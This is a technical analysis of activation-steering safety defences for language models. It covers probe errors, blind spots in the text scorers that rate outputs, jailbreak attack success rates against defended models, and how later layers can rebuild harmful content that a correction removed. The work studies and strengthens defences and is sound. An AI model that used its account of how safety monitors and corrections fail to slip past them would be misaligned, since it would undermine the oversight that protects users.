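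A state with two entries is enough to show the difference. Suppose toxic texts produce the state $(2, 2)$ and harmless texts produce $(-2, -2)$, and the later layers use only the second entry, producing toxic text whenever it is positive. In the training data, both entries carry the same information, so many probes classify every example correctly. Suppose training a probe happens to give the weights $w = (3, 1)$. The toxic state $h = (2, 2)$ then scores $w^\top h = 8$.

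With a threshold of $p = 0.5$, LiSeCo's formula adds $-\tfrac{8}{10}(3,1) = (-2.4, -0.8)$, giving a new state of $(-0.4, 1.2)$. This state is on the probe's boundary, but its second entry is still positive, so the model still writes toxic text. A stricter threshold of $0.005$ gives a state of about $(-1.99, 0.67)$. The probe's toxicity probability is now half a percent, but the text is still toxic. The formula makes the smallest change that reaches the boundary, so it mostly changes the first entry, which has the larger weight in the probe but no effect on the text in this example.

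Tightening the threshold lowers the second entry each time. In a real model, where some prompts are closer to toxic text than others, this would make the toxic share fall steadily without disappearing, much as in the plots. The example doesn't prove this happened, but it shows that the results are compatible with a perfectly accurate probe.

The comparison between tasks also suggests that probe accuracy isn't what limits control. The probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity at the middle layers, a little over 80% for sentiment and nearly always for language. But LiSeCo moved sentiment over a wider range than toxicity, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if control depended mainly on accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also rule out the form of the labels as an explanation, because toxicity and language both have labels that are nearly all 0 or 1, yet control was worst for toxicity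 and best for language.

### Detecting and steering

SaP makes a similar comparison between two probes on the same task. Chen and colleagues trained a plain neural classifier with about as many parameters as the polytope, and steered the model with each, using the same search procedure. They measured attack success on HarmBench, a benchmark that combines harmful requests with standard methods of getting a model to comply. The rates below are means over eight attacks, calculated from the paper's rate for each attack.

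| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Test accuracy, neural classifier | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| Attack success, no defence | 7.0% | 50.2% | 18.5% |
| Attack success, steering with polytope | 0.05% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Attack success, steering with neural classifier | 5.7% | 43.6% | 5.9% |

On every model, the neural classifier detects unsafe states better than the polytope but steers worse. GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, succeeded 30% of the time against the undefended Llama2-7B. Steering with the polytope cut this to 0.40%, while steering with the classifier cut it only to 27.10%. On Ministral-8B, three of the eight attacks succeeded more often with classifier steering than with no defence. AutoPrompt's success rate rose most, from 48.3% to 74.3%.

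This ranking doesn't hold for a ninth attack, Adaptive Attack, which searches for prompts that work on the specific model being attacked. On Llama2-7B, the classifier cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 0% and the polytope cut it to 2%, but the gap between 0% and 2% may be a single prompt. On Qwen2-1.5B, the success rate stayed at 100% with either defense.

Chen and colleagues attribute the polytope's advantage to its better geometric model of the hidden states. That is plausible, but tuning may also contribute. SaP's penalty weights differ from model to model, and weights chosen for the polytope may not suit the classifier. The search also follows the classifier's gradient, so it may find a nearby state that the classifier scores as safe but the later layers process much as before. Test accuracy wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the test states all come from real text. The polytope's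 flat faces are probably not essential, since BarrierSteer's barriers are neural networks and Tran and colleagues report lower attack success with them than with SaP.

Chen and colleagues also tried the polytope only as a detector, replacing each token it flagged with "Sorry". On Ministral-8B, the mean success rate over the eight attacks was 0.2%, compared with 1.7% under steering, and the rate for Adaptive Attack was 0% rather than 14%. This defence changes the text directly, so it doesn't depend on how the model responds to a corrected state.

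On the same model, it cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.4% to 28.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So the polytope must have flagged many harmless answers. Steering responds to the same flags, but accuracy with steering was 63.3%. On the flagged questions, either the search stopped outside the polytope, which the soft penalty allows, or it moved the state inside and the model gave the same answer anyway. The low attack success rates suggest that steering usually does change harmful answers, but Chen and colleagues note that under many attacks the steered Ministral-8B writes incoherent text. The attack success rate counts such text as a success for the defence, just as it counts a clear refusal.

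To separate the effect of detection from that of correction, Tran and colleagues kept BarrierSteer's learned barrier but used it only to decide when to intervene. When the barrier flagged a state, they applied one of two fixed corrections. One added the difference between the average safe and average unsafe states, and the other removed the state's component along that difference. Both reduced attack success much less than BarrierSteer did. Tran and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from adapting the direction and size of each correction, not from detection alone.

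The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the text is safe because the states reach the learned safe set. A fixed change can leave a state outside the set, so the two versions differ from BarrierSteer in both where the states end up and how they are moved. Separating these effects would require comparing corrections that move states in different directions but reach the same barrier value. If the text were equally safe after each correction, the barrier value would be a good guide to the text's safety. If not, the direction of the correction would also matter.

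### What the text scorer misses

All these results depend on a text scorer, which can be wrong. In the current LiSeCo experiments, the same toxicity classifier rates both the comments used to train the probes and the text that the corrected model writes. Cheng and colleagues do this deliberately, because their guarantee concerns whatever scoring function the user supplies. This favours LiSeCo, because the probes are trained and the output is judged on the same definition of toxicity. A disagreement about what "toxic" means is therefore unlikely to explain the toxic text that remained.

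Any harm the classifier overlooks is missing from both the training labels and the results. The first version of the paper partly avoided this problem by training the probes on human labels and judging the output with a classifier trained on Twitter data. The language task in the current version has the same advantage, because the probes learned from the known language of each sentence and a separate classifier judged the output. A shared scorer therefore can't explain the task's near-complete success.

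BarrierSteer uses the HarmBench classifier, a language model with 13 billion parameters, both to label the responses that train the barriers and to decide whether the defended model's responses are harmful. If the classifier mislabels a training response, every token in that response gets the wrong label. The test prompts cover different harmful behaviours from those in training, but if the classifier fails to recognise a kind of harm, it will miss it in both training and testing.

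To see what such mistakes do to a reported rate, let $\pi$ be the true share of unsafe texts, $m$ the share of those that the scorer misses, and $f$ the share of safe texts that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

$$R = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f.$$

The scorer's false alarms and misses can partly cancel when $R$ is well above zero, but not when $R$ is zero. In that case the scorer has flagged nothing, so there are no false alarms, and every text on which a careful human would disagree with it is a miss. If humans disagreed on 2% of the texts, the true rate would be 2%.

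A reported zero also has sampling error. If none of $n$ independent texts is unsafe, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Tran and colleagues report 0.00% for Gemma-2-9B over nine attacks on 80 behaviours, which is 720 cases if each attack is run once on each behaviour. If those cases were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.4%, but nine attacks on the same behaviour hardly are. Counting only the 80 behaviours as independent cases would raise the limit to nearly 4%. If the scorer misses a fixed share $m$ of unsafe texts, the limit rises to $3/(n(1-m))$, so missing one in ten makes little difference and missing half doubles it.

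The more serious problem is that a defence can change $m$. Suppose an undefended model writes 1,000 answers, of which humans would call 100 unsafe, and the scorer catches 90 of these, missing 10%. Suppose a defence trained on the scorer's labels then prevents exactly those 90 answers. The scorer misses all 10 unsafe answers that remain, so the reported unsafe rate falls to zero while the true rate is 1%. The 10% miss rate measured on the undefended model no longer applies.

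A real defence might do better by preventing some of the ten missed answers too, because their hidden states may be similar to those of the other 90. The reported rate is zero either way. The shared scorer can also distort comparisons between defences. A method trained on the scorer's labels has learned to avoid what that scorer flags, which can give it a better score than a defence that only adds a safety reminder to the prompt.

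It is therefore most useful to measure a scorer's agreement with humans on the defended model's own answers, especially those the scorer passed. If people read 300 randomly chosen passed answers and found none unsafe, we could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all passed answers are unsafe. A second scorer not used in training would be cheaper than human review, but it may miss some of the same harms as the first.

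## Errors of the probe that draws the boundary

Even with a perfect text scorer, the probe would still make errors of its own, including on text that closely resembles its training data.

### False negatives inside the learned safe set

Suppose a model produces 1,000 hidden states, 50 of them from unsafe text, and a probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly, roughly the accuracy of LiSeCo's toxicity probes. The probe accepts 855 of the 950 safe states and 5 of the 50 unsafe ones, so the learned safe set contains 860 states, of which about 0.6% are false negatives. If the probe classified only 80% of each kind correctly, roughly the accuracy of LiSeCo's sentiment probes, the set would contain 770 states, 10 of them (1.3%) unsafe.

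Even a stronger invariance theorem wouldn't lower this share of unsafe states, because all 860 states are already inside the set. LiSeCo doesn't change them. BarrierSteer may slow a state that is nearing the boundary from inside, but it can't distinguish the five unsafe states from the safe ones, because their barrier values are similar.

The probe is still useful, since unsafe states make up 5% of all states but only 0.6% of the accepted ones. However, it triggers 140 corrections, 95 of which change harmless states.

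Two probes with 90% accuracy can also miss very different shares of unsafe states. LiSeCo's toxicity data contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so accuracy is roughly the average of the share of unsafe states caught and the share of safe states accepted. A probe that catches 99% of unsafe states and accepts 81% of safe ones therefore has the same accuracy as one that catches 81% and accepts 99%. In the example, unsafe states would make up less than 0.1% of accepted states with the first probe and 1% with the second.

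Lowering the threshold makes any probe more cautious. At 0.005, LiSeCo's best setting, the probe should miss fewer toxic comments than at 0.5 and correct more harmless ones. How many it still misses depends on how many toxic comments get the very lowest scores, which is almost impossible to infer from its overall accuracy.

More training data of the same kind would probably not help much. Cheng and Amo Alonso cut the training set for Llama's toxicity probes from about 24,000 comments to 250 without severely reducing their accuracy. The remaining errors therefore seem to come less from a shortage of examples than from the labels, the flat boundary or what the last token's state contains.

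LiSeCo checks every token at some two dozen layers, but probes at neighbouring layers are likely to misclassify the same texts. They are all trained on the same labels, and each layer's hidden state is the previous layer's state plus an update. If the probes erred independently, a state that one missed would almost certainly be caught by another.

Probes seem to be more accurate on newer models. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each of the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels. On Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, the accuracy of their main method ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs. On the older and smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the best of three training methods reached only 72.6% for misinformation. Accuracy varied by about 8 percentage points with the choice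 of model and only about 3 with the choice of layer. False negatives may therefore become rarer as models improve, but a probe with good average accuracy can still barely detect one category of harm.

Using a separate probe for each category also raises the overall rate of false alarms. If 14 probes each wrongly rejected 3% of harmless states, and their errors were independent, together they would reject 35% of harmless states. Loosening the thresholds would reduce these false alarms, but the probes would then miss more harmful states.

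### What an enforced score is worth

LiSeCo corrects the other 140 states in the example by moving each one exactly onto the limit, and their risk is harder to estimate. With a limit of 0.5, the probe gives even odds that a corrected state is toxic, which is as uncertain as it can be. With a limit of 0.005, the probe's estimate falls to 1 in 200.

The probe's score can be read as a probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about one in 200 texts that score 0.005 should be toxic. Cheng and Amo Alonso try to calibrate the toxicity and sentiment probes by fitting them to the scorer's numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no labels.

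But calibration describes texts that score 0.005 without correction. The corrected states have this score because the software set it, whether or not the correction made the text that follows harmless. The score therefore can't show how many of the 45 unsafe states the correction fixed. The correction also erases the difference between a state that scored 0.6 and one that scored 0.99, since both score 0.005 afterwards. Similarly, a high temperature is evidence of infection, but a normal temperature after a dose of paracetamol doesn't show that the infection has gone.

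A correction can also move a state to a region where the probe had no training data. Suppose the second entry of the hidden state is zero in every training text, and toxicity depends on the first entry. Each training text then gets the same score from the weights $(1, 0)$ as from $(1, 3)$, so validation can't distinguish them. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ corrects the state $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$, which scores 0. A probe with weights $(1, 3)$ corrects it to $(1.8, -0.6)$, which also scores 0, although the first entry has hardly changed. No training text produced a state like $(1.8, -0.6)$, so the data don't show that it is harmless. Real hidden states vary at least slightly in every direction, so the effect should be milder in practice, but high validation accuracy doesn't rule it out.

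Hidden states can also look safer without any change to the request. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model for an unrelated purpose, such as getting output in a fixed data format, moved the states of harmful prompts towards the region that harmless ones usually occupy.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A correction can change the text only if later layers use the information it alters. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a test for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from the hidden states and checked whether the model got worse at its task. They used the test to study which linguistic properties BERT, an earlier language model, uses to predict words from the text on both sides.

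To remove a property, they train a linear probe for it, delete the directions the probe uses from every hidden state, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until the probe beats always guessing the most common answer by no more than about one point. They also delete the same number of random directions as a control, since deleting any directions might do damage. The table shows the results for states from which BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the word itself was visible in the input.

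| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest answer | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deleting the property | Word prediction after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
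| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes can identify where phrases start and end with 83% to 85% accuracy, but deleting this information didn't hurt word prediction. Deleting the coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance for word prediction, though six is too few to establish much. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage.

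Information that is useless at this point in the network may still matter elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting the boundary information did lower its score by about one point.

Like the phrase probes, a safety probe could be accurate on validation data but detect information that the rest of the network does not use. Enforcing its score would then leave the text unchanged. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a similar case in models that take images as well as text, where removing a standard harm-detecting direction changed the responses about as little as a random intervention did. Engineers could run the same comparison on a safety probe before relying on it.

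### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe on a chat model might be meant to detect whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. The two usually go together, so a probe can easily learn one when its designers meant the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2).

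They compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the fixed marker that the software adds after the request. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the states from the model's mistakes.

At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those for harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the marker, the pattern reversed, so the states there grouped by whether the model would refuse. The difference between the two averages gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the marker. On Llama2, the cosine similarity of these directions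 was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Adding either direction to a model's hidden states can make it refuse harmless requests. On Llama3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, although the harmfulness direction was much weaker on the other two models. To tell the effects apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to switch the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect how later layers assess the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether the answer sounds like a refusal.

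*HARC* (2026) extracts the same pair of directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction into components for different kinds of refusal.

A model can also carry information about harm without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models then began to comply with harmful requests that weren't in the training examples, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. A harmfulness probe would still have detected the requests while the models answered them.

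A correction can therefore backfire if the probe has learned to detect the harmfulness of the request. When the software moves the state to the harmless side, the user's request stays the same, but the later layers process it more like a harmless one, so the model may be more willing to answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No" to the question about harm.

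SaP and BarrierSteer probably avoid this problem because they train on labelled responses, where a refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe. Their low attack success rates support this. But when a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in the data and accepts nearly all the harmless ones, validation accuracy can't show whether a probe has learned to detect harmfulness or refusal.

Average accuracy can also understate how often a probe misses harmful requests that the model would otherwise accept. A defence is needed only for those requests, so its miss rate should be measured on them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and tested it on plainly worded harmful requests that each model had accepted. It caught 93.9% of them on Llama2, but only 59.3% on Llama3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. The miss rate will be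 higher on accepted requests than on harmful requests in general if whatever makes a request hard for the probe to recognise also makes the model accept it.

### Margins and calibrated thresholds

Engineers usually deal with an imperfect measurement by leaving a margin. Singh and colleagues do this for their smooth substitute score. If the substitute never differs from the real score by more than $\eta$, a margin of $\varepsilon$ on the substitute leaves a margin of at least $\varepsilon - \eta$ on the real score. A margin of 0.10 therefore leaves at least 0.06 when the maximum error is 0.04, but is too small when the maximum error is 0.12.

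When both scores come from neural networks, each gives a value at every point of the space, so one can try to bound the largest difference between them. Bounding that difference is much harder when the real score is a human judgement of harm. People judge texts, so they can't judge a corrected state that no text produces. They also disagree, so it is unclear whose judgement the probe should match. And a single word such as "not" can reverse a judgement, so agreement on many texts doesn't limit the error on the next one.

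Even one false negative can make the bound useless. If the human verdict is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one, a probe that gives an unsafe text a score of 0.40 has an error of 0.60, which is larger than any margin that fits below a threshold of 0.50. LiSeCo's toxicity probes make errors of this size on validation comments. They misclassify about one in ten, and since the scorer rates most comments close to 0 or 1, the error on a typical misclassified comment must be about 0.5 or more. A margin of 0.10 would protect against small inaccuracies in the score, but not against errors this large.

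A limit on how often the probe misses an unsafe state on average is a weaker guarantee than a limit on its worst error, but it is easier to get. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes few assumptions about the classifier, limits the average miss rate by ranking states. Suppose an engineer collects 999 states from unsafe texts, sorts them by probe score, and then accepts a new state only if it scores below the tenth lowest. A new unsafe state drawn in the same way as the 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that the probe accepts it is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. With $n$ collected states and the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, the limit is $k/(n+1)$.

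This works for any probe, but a poor one may need a threshold so low that it also rejects most harmless states. In the example with 1,000 states, a probe with a 1% miss rate would accept an average of 0.5 unsafe states. If it still accepted 70% of the 950 harmless states, less than 0.1% of accepted states would be unsafe, compared with 0.6% before.

The guarantee holds only on average, so a probe could satisfy it while missing every unsafe state in one rare category. It no longer applies once an attacker or a new topic changes the kind of text. It also doesn't cover corrected states, because the software sets their scores. They aren't drawn in the same way as the 999, so their place in the ranking doesn't measure the risk.

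An average guarantee that includes the effect of corrections has to be based on finished text. An engineer can run the defended model at several thresholds, have a scorer judge the answers, pick a threshold, and confirm the result on fresh prompts. This bounds the average rate at which the scorer rejects answers to prompts of the same kind. The calculation doesn't use the invariance proof, so it would work equally well for a defence without one.

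## How later layers can rebuild what a correction removed

After a correction at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, twelve more layers run before the model picks a token. These layers add to the corrected state and can bring back what the correction removed, using the directions it left unchanged and the keys and values of earlier positions. This can happen even when the probe scored the original state correctly and the correction moved it to exactly the right score.

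### Rebuilding from other directions

Take a hidden state with two entries, $(2, 1.5)$, in a model where harmful text tends to raise both. The probe uses only the first entry and accepts states where it is zero or less. The smallest correction therefore sets the first entry to 0 and keeps the second, giving $(0, 1.5)$. Suppose the next layer has a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 1).$$

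The output is $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$ for the original state and $0 + 3 - 1 = 2$ for the corrected state. The correction halves the output, but the unit stays active because most of its input comes from the second entry.

A transformer layer adds its output to the state it receives. If this unit's output goes into the first entry, the corrected state leaves the layer as $(2, 1.5)$, the same as before the correction. A probe that uses the first entry would therefore reject it again. The guarantee at the earlier layer still holds, because the state there scored 0. The correction also had some effect, since without it the first entry would now be 6.

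A stricter threshold can prevent this. The unit outputs 0 once the first entry is $-2$ or lower. At $-2$, a sigmoid probe with weights $(1, 0)$ gives a toxicity probability of about 0.12. LiSeCo's best threshold, 0.005, would push the entry down to about $-5.3$. But another unit in the layer that computes $\max(0, 2x_2 - 1)$ would output 2 at every threshold, because it doesn't use the first entry.

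The probe's direction may also be inefficient. Moving the state to $(1.2, -0.1)$ switches off both units with a step of length 1.8, shorter than the probe's step of 2. The probe would still reject that state, because its first entry is positive.

Real hidden states seem to have a lot of this redundancy. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from BERT, they had to delete 264 of its 768 directions before a linear probe could no longer find it. BarrierSteer's curved barriers still have this problem because they correct each token along a single direction, even though that direction can vary from state to state.

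### Leakage through stored keys and values

Later layers may be able to copy the harmful content from an earlier position instead of recomputing it. LiSeCo and BarrierSteer correct only the position that is about to produce a token, so they leave nearly all of the prompt's states unchanged. As the model processes a harmful request, every layer stores keys and values computed from those states.

Suppose that attention at layer 21 gives half its weight to the current position, whose state was corrected, and half to a word in the request, and that it copies the first entry of each state. That entry is 0 at the corrected position and 2 at the request word, so the attention output is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Adding this output to the corrected state raises its first entry from 0 to 1, which puts the state back on the unsafe side.

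A correction can also reduce the leak, because the layer computes its query from the corrected state. If the new query matches the request less well and the weight on that word falls to 0.1, attention adds only 0.2. The size of the leak therefore depends on how the correction changes attention, which the probe doesn't measure.

The correction cannot affect most of the store. Suppose a 32-layer model has processed a 200-token prompt and written 100 tokens. The store then holds keys and values for about 300 positions at 32 layers, or 9,600 sets. Corrections at layer 20 can affect only the sets from the twelve later layers at about 100 positions, which is one in eight. LiSeCo corrects every layer after the eighth, so it can affect about a quarter. These counts are a weak measure of influence, though, because attention may concentrate on a few positions.

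Leakage may explain why Gemma-2-2b kept writing English for several tokens after LiSeCo began steering it towards Spanish. The English prompt stays in the store, and its share of the context shrinks only as Spanish tokens accumulate. In one sample that Cheng and Amo Alonso print, the corrected Mistral-7B continued the opening of an English poem with two full sentences in Spanish, began the next with "The sunrise", and then returned to Spanish. Leakage may have caused this switch to English, but so may the experiment's penalty on repeated tokens, since the model had just used the Spanish for "the sun".

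A direct test would correct the prompt's states as well and check whether the lag disappears. Editing them is feasible, since ReFT, an earlier steering method, already edits only the prompt's states.

### Self-repair

In both examples, the later layers run the same computation they would have run without the correction. Experiments on damaged models have also found self-repair, in which later components contribute more because an earlier one is missing.

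*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes the best-known case. When the researchers replaced a layer's output in the language model Chinchilla 7B with that layer's output on other prompts for the same task, later layers compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, with their outputs on general text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

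Rushing and Nanda identified two ways a model can compensate for the removal of an attention head. Before the output step, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so removing one part of it enlarges the rest. This could restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect. Some neurons in late layers also normally counteract the head's effect, and they do so less once the head is removed.

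Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this opposition in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, by asking them whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the statement's effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed their activity by degrees. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal activity and $\lambda = -1$ is the activity for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At $\lambda = 0$, halfway between, the neurons carry no information about which statement is true. Between $-1$ and $1$, the contribution of a later component to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

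$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

For example, if $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the component normally contributes $-1$, which works against the right answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes $+1$, and at $\lambda = -1$ it contributes $+3$. The component responds to the core neurons in the same way in all three cases, even though it looks like a backup that switches on when they fail.

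Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu identified components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 52 reliably opposed those neurons, 16 reliably supported them, and 13 showed no reliable response. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

When Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to the opposite value, the models kept 43% to 47% of their original preference for the right answer. Later layers rebuilt only part of that, because some of the information never passed through the core neurons. The researchers tested a single task with a one-word answer and leave open whether the pattern extends to longer text.

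*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similarly graded response in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Retrieval heads look up information from earlier in the text. As the experiment removed ten of them one at a time, the backup from other components grew. Blocking only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads produced almost no backup, so the response seems to depend on indirect effects through other components.

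If later layers undid a fixed share of every safety correction, a stricter threshold could make up for the loss as long as that share was below 100%. For example, if they undid 60%, a correction that lowers the score by 5 would have a net effect of 2, and the software would have to aim for a reduction of 12.5 to achieve 5. LiSeCo's results are consistent with this, since stricter thresholds steadily reduced the proportion of toxic text, but they are also consistent with other explanations.

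Later layers can also reverse part of what earlier layers add in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what consecutive layers add to the hidden state, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution sometimes made the next layer push the state in the direction of what was missing.

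Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how a layer responds to a small change in each direction. A response of $-1$ cancels the change, 0 leaves it alone, and $+0.5$ enlarges it by half. Where one layer was reversing an earlier one, the responses along the main directions of the earlier layer's contribution clustered near $-1$ and $+0.5$. A small safety correction would therefore vanish within one layer if it lay along a direction with response $-1$, and grow by half if it lay along one with response $+0.5$.

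An engineer could calculate this response for a probe's direction before deciding which layer to correct. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer doesn't reverse. They also suspect that such reversals are why steering often needs very large changes to work, but they tested neither idea.

In the experiment closest to a safety correction, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) changed models' hidden states throughout writing to steer them away from the topic of their task. They report in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic, even though the steering continued. The rate of these explicit restarts was 3.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and lower for smaller models.

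Once a few on-topic tokens are in the context, later tokens can attend to them, which should help the model stay on topic. But McKenzie and colleagues found that recent on-topic tokens didn't fully explain the recovery. They also identified 26 internal features linked to the recovery, and switching these off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. They warn that the same resistance could interfere with steering meant to help.

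Most of these experiments removed or altered components that the model was using for an ordinary task, and none applied a safety correction. The repair was usually partial. The results make it plausible that later layers weaken a safety correction, but they don't show by how much.

### What concept erasure proves

One remedy would be to remove the unwanted property from every direction that carries it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that hides a property from all linear probes at once, while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. A property is hidden in this sense if no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss (the penalty for wrong scores that training is meant to minimise) than one that ignores the state and gives every text the same score.

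No linear probe can do better than one that gives every text the same score exactly when the average hidden state is the same for both classes, say toxic and harmless texts. Equal averages are enough because, for a convex loss such as the cross-entropy used to train LiSeCo's probes, a probe's average loss within each class is at least its loss at that class's average state. When the averages are equal, a probe that gives every text the score of that shared average state does at least as well as the original probe.

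Let $\mu$ be the average of all states, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $\delta$ the difference between the toxic and harmless averages. For a property with two classes, and when $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula is

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

Suppose the two-entry example has equal numbers of harmful and harmless states, which average $(2, 1.5)$ and $(-2, -1.5)$ respectively. The formula moves both averages to $(0, 0)$, where both units output 0. The smallest correction moved $(2, 1.5)$ to $(0, 1.5)$, which hides the harm from a probe that uses the first entry, but a new probe could still find it in the second.

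Even a linear probe can sometimes use the property when the two groups have equal averages. If three toxic texts score $-1$, $-1$ and $2$, and three harmless ones score $1$, $1$ and $-2$, both groups average 0. But a rule that labels every negative score toxic is right for four of the six texts.

The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear calculations, and every later layer is nonlinear. Suppose that after erasure, harmful texts produce the number $-2$ or $2$ equally often, while harmless texts always produce 0. Both averages are 0, so the property is hidden in the sense of the theorem. But a layer with two simple units can compute

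$$\max(0, x - 1) + \max(0, -x - 1),$$

which is 1 for every harmful text and 0 for every harmless one. After this layer, a linear probe can separate the two perfectly. Belrose and colleagues also apply their formula at every layer in turn, which removes whatever one layer has rebuilt before the next layer starts.

Even the model's output step, which only multiplies the state by a matrix and applies the softmax, may recover an erased property. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that under certain assumptions a classifier of this form with two options can't recover the property. With more than two options, it sometimes can. In the example above, suppose three tokens have the scores $x$, $-x$ and $1$. The first is the most likely when $x = 2$, the second when $x = -2$, and the third when $x = 0$, so the model favours different tokens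 after harmful and harmless texts. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so many more such patterns are possible.

### Correcting one layer or many

LiSeCo corrects the state again after each layer, so it can catch content that a layer has rebuilt. In its language test, correcting every layer from index 8 up worked much better than correcting a single middle layer. Cheng and Amo Alonso report the same pattern across domains.

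We would expect this if later layers rebuild what a single correction removes, but it doesn't prove that they do. Many corrections add up to a larger total change. Each layer's probe also has its own weights, so together the corrections cover more directions. In the two-entry example, a second probe that used the second entry would bring the state to $(0, 0)$ even if no layer had rebuilt anything.

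It seems to matter which layers the software corrects, as well as how many. On Llama, correcting the first eight layers worked barely better than correcting one middle layer, and on Gemma it worked no better.

Correcting more layers can also damage the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso measured perplexity, which is how unexpected the text is to another language model. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text. When they extended the corrections from the upper layers to all layers, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 21.5 on Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 on Mistral, but stayed between 10 and 11 on Gemma.

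LiSeCo already computes the probe's score just before each correction, which would help to detect rebuilding. If a layer rebuilds the property, the score should rise back over the limit between one correction and the next. To check that the layer caused the rise, an engineer could apply the next probe to the corrected state before and after adding the layer's output. The difference between the two scores is the layer's contribution.

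BarrierSteer corrects only layer 20 and still prevents most harmful answers. This is the best evidence that rebuilding by later layers is limited in practice. The table gives the attack success rates that Tran and colleagues measured without and with the defence, and the number of layers after the correction in each model.

| Model | Layers after layer 20 | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive Attack |
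|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 16 | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
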